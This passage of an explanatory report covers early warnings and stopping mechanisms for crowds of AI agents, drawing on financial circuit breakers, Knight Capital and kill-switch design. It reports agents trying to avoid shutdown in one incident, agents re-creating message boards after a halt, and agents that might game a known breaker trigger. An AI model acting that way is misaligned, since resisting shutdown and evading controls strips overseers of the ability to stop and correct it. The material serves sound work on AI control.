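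| Feedback gain | Rounds until a tenth of a disturbance is left | Variance of the readings, compared with no feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 1.3 times |
| 0.8 | 10 | 2.8 times |
| 0.95 | 45 | 10 times |

In 2012, Lei Dai and colleagues found this slowing in laboratory yeast, where populations closer to collapse took longer to recover from a disturbance. Markets seem to behave differently. Vishwesha Guttal and colleagues reported in 2016 that major stock market crashes did not follow such a slowdown, although prices became more variable beforehand.

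Recovery time could still be useful for agents that share a service. In the server example, a queue of 70 clears in 14 steps when customers send 30 new requests per step, but takes 70 steps when they send 34. Slower recovery therefore shows that spare capacity is running out. It can't predict a surge large enough to push the queue past 140. It also gives no warning when thousands of copies read the same false report on the same morning, because nothing builds up first.

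Financial researchers have argued for over a decade about another early warning, VPIN. David Easley, Marcos López de Prado and Maureen O'Hara designed it to show when market makers are likely to lose money to better-informed traders, and so to withdraw. It divides trading into buckets of equal volume and estimates how much of each bucket buyers initiated and how much sellers initiated. If buyers initiated 700 contracts in a bucket of 1,000 and sellers initiated 300, the imbalance is 400, or 0.4 of the bucket. VPIN is the average of this fraction over recent buckets, typically the last 50.

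VPIN's inventors reported in 2011 that it had reached its highest level on record just before the Flash Crash. Torben Andersen and Oleg Bondarenko tested it again and concluded in 2014 that it had peaked after the crash. They also found that it predicted short-term volatility poorly, and that most of its predictive power came from a mechanical link with trading volume. The inventors rejected these criticisms in a published reply.

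The critics have the stronger case if the measure is to be used as an alarm. The inventors' method infers from price movements which side was eager to trade. Different ways of inferring this can make the measure peak at different times, and an operator has to choose one before the crash. Andersen and Bondarenko also argue that a new warning measure should have to outperform simple ones, and it is fair to demand the same of any alarm for AI agents.

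In simulations, Kohli's index of market fragility partly predicted the size of the worst falls that AI agents caused. The index combines the volatility of share prices, the fluctuations in agents' total trading, and how strongly trades move prices. Kohli simulated 240 markets with randomly chosen features and used the index from the first half of each simulation to forecast the worst agent-caused falls in the second half. In 80 markets held out for testing, the index explained 56% of the variation in the size of those falls (on a logarithmic scale). On their own, fluctuations in agents' trading explained 35%, the agents' share of the market explained 23%, and the concentration of model providers explained none.

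The comparison leaves out the most obvious alternative, price volatility by itself. The simulated markets also came from the same model that the formula was based on, which gave the index an advantage it wouldn't have in a real market. Including the estimated feedback gain didn't improve the forecasts, probably because the gain was small in these simulations. It should matter more in a market close to a runaway fall.

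### Measuring similarity without sharing data

Competing firms can't show each other their clients' trades, which makes it hard to find out whether all their agents are doing the same thing. Kohli's method needs only a total. Each firm rescales every client's daily net trading so that it has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, then adds up the results. If 1,000 clients' agents act independently, purchases and sales mostly cancel, and the square of the total averages 1,000. If they all act identically, it averages 1,000,000. For *N* clients whose trades have an average correlation of *r*, it averages

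*N* + *N*(*N* − 1)*r*

With 1,000 clients, an average of 300,700 therefore means that *r* is 0.3.

The firms can calculate the total without revealing their own parts of it. In a simple version, each pair of firms agrees on a secret random number, which one firm adds to its figure and the other subtracts. Each figure then looks random to the supervisor, but the secret numbers cancel when the supervisor adds up all the figures. The method also adds noise to the total so nobody can work out what a particular client did. The supervisor knows the variance of this noise and subtracts it from the average square.

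The noise matters less as the number of clients grows. With 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting Kohli tested, the typical error in the measured similarity was 0.2%. Noise affected an automatic breaker much more, because the breaker acted on each day's noisy total, while the similarity estimate averaged out the noise over 1,260 days. Noise set off the breaker on an extra 23% of days, and the breaker reduced the worst falls by only 24%, compared with 41% when it used exact figures. With a million clients or more, the noise made almost no difference.

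The method suits actions that can be added up, such as orders, withdrawals or requests to a server. It wouldn't work for messages between coding agents.

### Testing the group before release

A company can look for dangerous reactions before it gives its agents real work. Reid and colleagues recommend starting in a closed test environment with a few agents and a short list of permitted actions, then making the test more realistic in stages. Testers should also cause faults on purpose. They can remove an agent, delay its replies, corrupt a result that others rely on, or make two tools contradict each other. They then watch whether the group contains the fault, amplifies it or recovers.

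One successful run proves little, because the same starting conditions can lead to different outcomes. If 1% of runs end in a serious failure, a company needs 299 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. That many runs is affordable when two agents work on a ten-minute task, but most companies couldn't afford it when 80 agents work for 12 hours, as in Anthropic's game-building experiment.

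After the tests, the company can release the agents to a small share of customers first. This limits the damage from most faults, but faults that appear only when many agents run at once can go unnoticed. Suppose each agent sends five requests a minute to a service that can handle 1,000 a minute. A trial with 20 agents uses a tenth of the capacity and runs smoothly, but a full release of 300 agents overloads the service. The company therefore also needs a test with simulated traffic at full scale.

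Test results also go out of date. Reid and colleagues give the example of a booking agent that passes its tests in a marketplace with a handful of rivals and faces dozens six months later. A company usually can't bring other companies' agents into its own test environment. It can build imitations, which are only as accurate as its guesses about the originals, or the companies can agree to test their agents together.

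Buyers can't count on developers to have done this work, since system cards still include few tests of several agents together. Even a thorough card couldn't cover a buyer's own combination of agents, tools and instructions.

### Limits, switches and pauses in finance

Stock markets have used automatic controls that limit or stop trading for decades. A pre-trade limit checks each order before it reaches the exchange. A kill switch cancels a firm's outstanding orders and blocks new ones. A price-band pause stops trading in a share or a whole market when the price moves too far.

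Knight Capital, an American trading firm, shows what can happen when the first two are missing or don't work. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, a technician had copied new software to only seven of Knight's eight servers. When the market opened on 1 August 2012, the eighth server ran a disused program that kept sending orders without registering that earlier ones had gone through. In about 45 minutes, Knight made more than 4 million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and it lost over $460 million.

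Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. Staff then tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven healthy servers, which made those servers run the old program as well. The account in which the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but no software enforced it, even though American rules already required brokers to have controls of this kind. An enforced limit, or a switch that cut the firm off from the exchanges, would have prevented most of the loss even if nobody understood the fault.

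Pauses have a more mixed record. After the Flash Crash, American exchanges began to pause trading in a share for five minutes when its price left a set band. On 24 August 2015, when share prices dropped sharply at the opening, this rule caused 1,278 pauses in 471 shares and funds. Many of these funds hold a basket of shares, and traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its basket by buying one and selling the other. With some of the shares paused, traders couldn't tell what a basket was worth or hedge their purchases, and some funds briefly traded far below the value of the shares they held. Each pause protected one share or fund but also removed information that traders elsewhere relied on.

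In January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker that stopped all trading in shares for 15 minutes if the main index moved by 5%, and for the rest of the day if it moved by 7%. It closed the market on its first day, 4 January. On 7 January the index fell by 5% within a quarter of an hour of the opening, and the loss reached 7% within a minute or two of trading resuming. The authorities suspended the breaker that evening. A common explanation is that investors rushed to sell before the market closed and so brought the closure forward. This fits the speed of the second fall, but Chinese shares kept falling later that month without the breaker, so the breaker was not the only cause of the decline.

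The design of a pause probably matters. The five-second pause of 2010 was too short to leave traders stuck in their positions, whereas China's two limits were so close together that hitting the first prompted traders to sell before the market reached the second.

### How a breaker performed in simulation

Researchers can use a simulation to compare settings that no exchange would test on real investors. Kohli tested a circuit breaker that caps agents' trading for a day once their combined orders pass a threshold. The loosest version took effect when those orders reached 30% of normal daily volume and capped them at 15%. The tightest took effect at 10% and capped them at 5%. The table compares these settings with other remedies when agents manage 5% of the market.

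| Remedy | Change in the worst falls caused by agents | Days on which the breaker acted |
|---|---|---|
| Loose breaker | −27% | 10% |
| Medium breaker | −35% | 15% |
| Tight breaker | −59% | 54% |
| Spreading each trade over five days | −24% | none |
| Spreading each trade over ten days | −36% | none |
| Different safety thresholds for each client | −52% | none |
| Medium breaker, five-day trades and different thresholds | −63% | 0.7% |

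The tight breaker works well but interferes with ordinary trading on more than half of all days. Varying the safety thresholds works nearly as well without stopping anyone. The combination reduces the falls most, and its breaker is rarely triggered. Kohli doesn't report results for the other two remedies together without a breaker, so it is unclear how much the breaker adds.

The best remedy depended on the rule that made agents sell. If they sold when prices became volatile, varying the thresholds reduced the worst falls by 65%, and slower trading reduced them by 19%. If they sold after a client had lost a certain amount, slower trading reduced the worst falls by 34%, while varying the thresholds had no clear effect. Kohli's simplified theory had suggested the opposite, which is a reason to test a remedy on the whole system before relying on it.

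In the replay of the 2020 crash, the combination cut the extra fall caused by agents from 8.6 percentage points to about 2.5, but the margin of error was as large as the result. The simulated agents also had fixed rules and couldn't rush to sell before the breaker acted, the way Chinese investors may have done, but real agents that can read about the breaker might.

### Stopping AI agents safely

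Each of these brakes has a counterpart for AI agents.

| In finance | For AI agents | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade limit | A cap on requests, spending or deletions, checked before each action | Many agents can each stay under their own cap |
| Kill switch | A command that stops an agent and everything it has started | Work may be left half finished |
| Cancelled trades | Rollback to an earlier saved version | Some actions can't be undone |
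| Price-band pause | A slowdown or pause of the whole group when a measure crosses a limit | Other systems may depend on the group |

Caps have to apply to the group as well as to each agent. If 1,000 agents may each spend $50 a day, together they can spend $50,000. In Anthropic's job-queue experiment, a cap on each agent would have prevented most of the flood, and a cap on the total would have worked no matter how many agents joined.

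The software also has to check a limit each time it acts. Reid and colleagues give the example of a buying agent that may spend up to $20,000. Its principal lowers the limit to $10,000 during several days of negotiation, but the agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. A stop command can fail in the same way if an agent checks for it only between tasks.

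When an agent stops, other agents it has started may keep running. Reid and colleagues recommend that a stop command pass down to all of them. Time limits can then shut down any that the command misses, and a cap on the number of agents limits what they can do in the meantime.

A group-wide pause usually has to start automatically. Constantin (2026) points out in *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns* that human herds are slow and uneven because people hesitate and panic at different speeds. Similar agents may react together too quickly for a manager to approve a pause.

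It is harder to decide whether to publish the conditions that trigger a pause. Reid and colleagues argue that participants shouldn't know the exact conditions, because their agents could exploit them, and China's experience supports this. But companies need to know how a pause will affect their work. After the Flash Crash, firms hesitated to buy because they didn't know which trades would be cancelled. A shared system could publish what happens during a pause and how it ends, while keeping the exact trigger secret.

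Halting an agent mid-task can itself cause damage. If an agent stops halfway through moving customer accounts to a new database, some accounts may exist in both places and others in neither. Each task therefore needs points where the agent can stop and leave everything working, and a saved copy from the last such point. If the agents accept deliveries or answer urgent calls, someone has to take over that work. Programs that an agent left running, such as the guard programs in the turf-war experiment, have to stop too. The shutdown switch must be out of the agents' reach, since many of the agents in Anthropic's mathematics incident tried to avoid being shut down.

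Rollback needs the same care. Knight's staff went back to an earlier version without knowing that it contained the fault, which spread it to every server. A company should practise a rollback before it needs one, and keep the logs that rolling back might erase. It should also restart agents a few at a time, because a backlog can overwhelm them, as one overwhelmed the program that managed AWS's machines. Restarting before removing the cause may achieve nothing. OpenAI's agents, for example, set up new message boards within about a day after testing resumed.

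### Who can pull the switch

Reid and colleagues sort groups of agents into three tiers, according to how much common control exists over them.

Under singular governance, one organisation runs every agent and can stop them all if it has given someone the authority to do so. Reviewers who can only approve or reject single actions can't halt a fight between agents. They need to be able to pause the work, withdraw permissions and undo recent changes. A company can test its reviewers by slipping known errors into their workload and measuring how many they catch at normal speed. It may also be wrong to believe it is under singular governance, if customers have begun to send their own agents.

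Under federated governance, several organisations share a system and agree on its rules. An online marketplace, for example, can suspend a seller's agent or slow everyone down, even though it can't inspect the agents. It can also delay deals for a cooling-off period, so that principals have time to cancel them. Participants have to agree beforehand who may order a pause and who pays for the lost business, because a firm losing money from a pause will dispute both.

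In open environments, agents meet on the internet with no common authority. An organisation can stop its own agents and cut off contact with others, but it can't stop a failure that is spreading among agents it doesn't run. Reid and colleagues report that the parts of a wider system for halting failures exist, including market circuit breakers, rollback in software registries, and teams that coordinate responses to cyberattacks. No standards body has brought the operators together to connect these parts, and it is unclear whether an operator that ordered a general halt would be legally protected against claims from those it interrupted.

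A large model provider could stop many agents at once by refusing their requests, since many agents depend on the same few models. This shared dependence lets one fault reach many agents, but it would also make them easier to stop. However, the provider would also stop healthy agents, including some that others rely on, and could not stop agents whose owners run the model on their own machines.

### Identifiers, incident reports and the law

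An operator must be able to identify the agents it needs to stop. Reid and colleagues recommend giving each running agent a lasting identifier, linked to a person or organisation responsible for it. An identifier for the model alone wouldn't distinguish a faulty copy from the working ones. Linking agents to the people or organisations behind them also shows how many separate parties are involved. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 people. A monitor that treated each agent as independent would greatly overestimate the variety of opinion there.

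Technical standards for such identifiers exist, but no widely trusted body exists to issue them. Cancelling an identifier is also difficult without a central register, because no reliable way exists to tell everyone who might rely on it. Current systems deal with this by making identifiers expire quickly, which suits an agent with a one-hour task better than one that runs for months.

Incident reports would help others recognise a build-up they haven't seen before. Public databases mostly contain failures that have already become news. Reid and colleagues note that companies find many subtler failures internally but seldom share them for fear of damaging their reputations. Members of a shared system can make reporting a condition of taking part. Such reporting could have saved time after the attack on Hugging Face, when the two companies worked separately for days on what turned out to be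 the same incident.

Few laws in force in late 2026 require any of these measures. Finance has the strictest rules. American brokers must have pre-trade limits, and EU firms that trade by algorithm must test their programs and be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once. These rules apply to an AI agent trading through such a firm just as they apply to any other program.

Elsewhere, the main legal duties concern incident reports and fall on developers of the most powerful models. Since January 2026, California has required these developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and the EU's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents. From December 2027 at the earliest, the Act will also require that the people overseeing a high-risk system can interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents, requires logs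 of agents' actions, but companies can choose whether to follow it.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) identifies correlated behaviour by agents as a new systemic risk for regulators. It claims that correlated behaviour by people is always intentional, which exaggerates the contrast with agents, because a bank run can happen without anyone organising it. It also reports that the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee recommended AI-specific stress tests by the end of 2026, but the committee can't compel regulators to carry them out.

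None of these rules requires a company outside finance to measure how its agents react to one another, or to be able to stop them as a group. For now, operators of marketplaces or shared codebases who want a common way to stop agents have to write one into their own terms.
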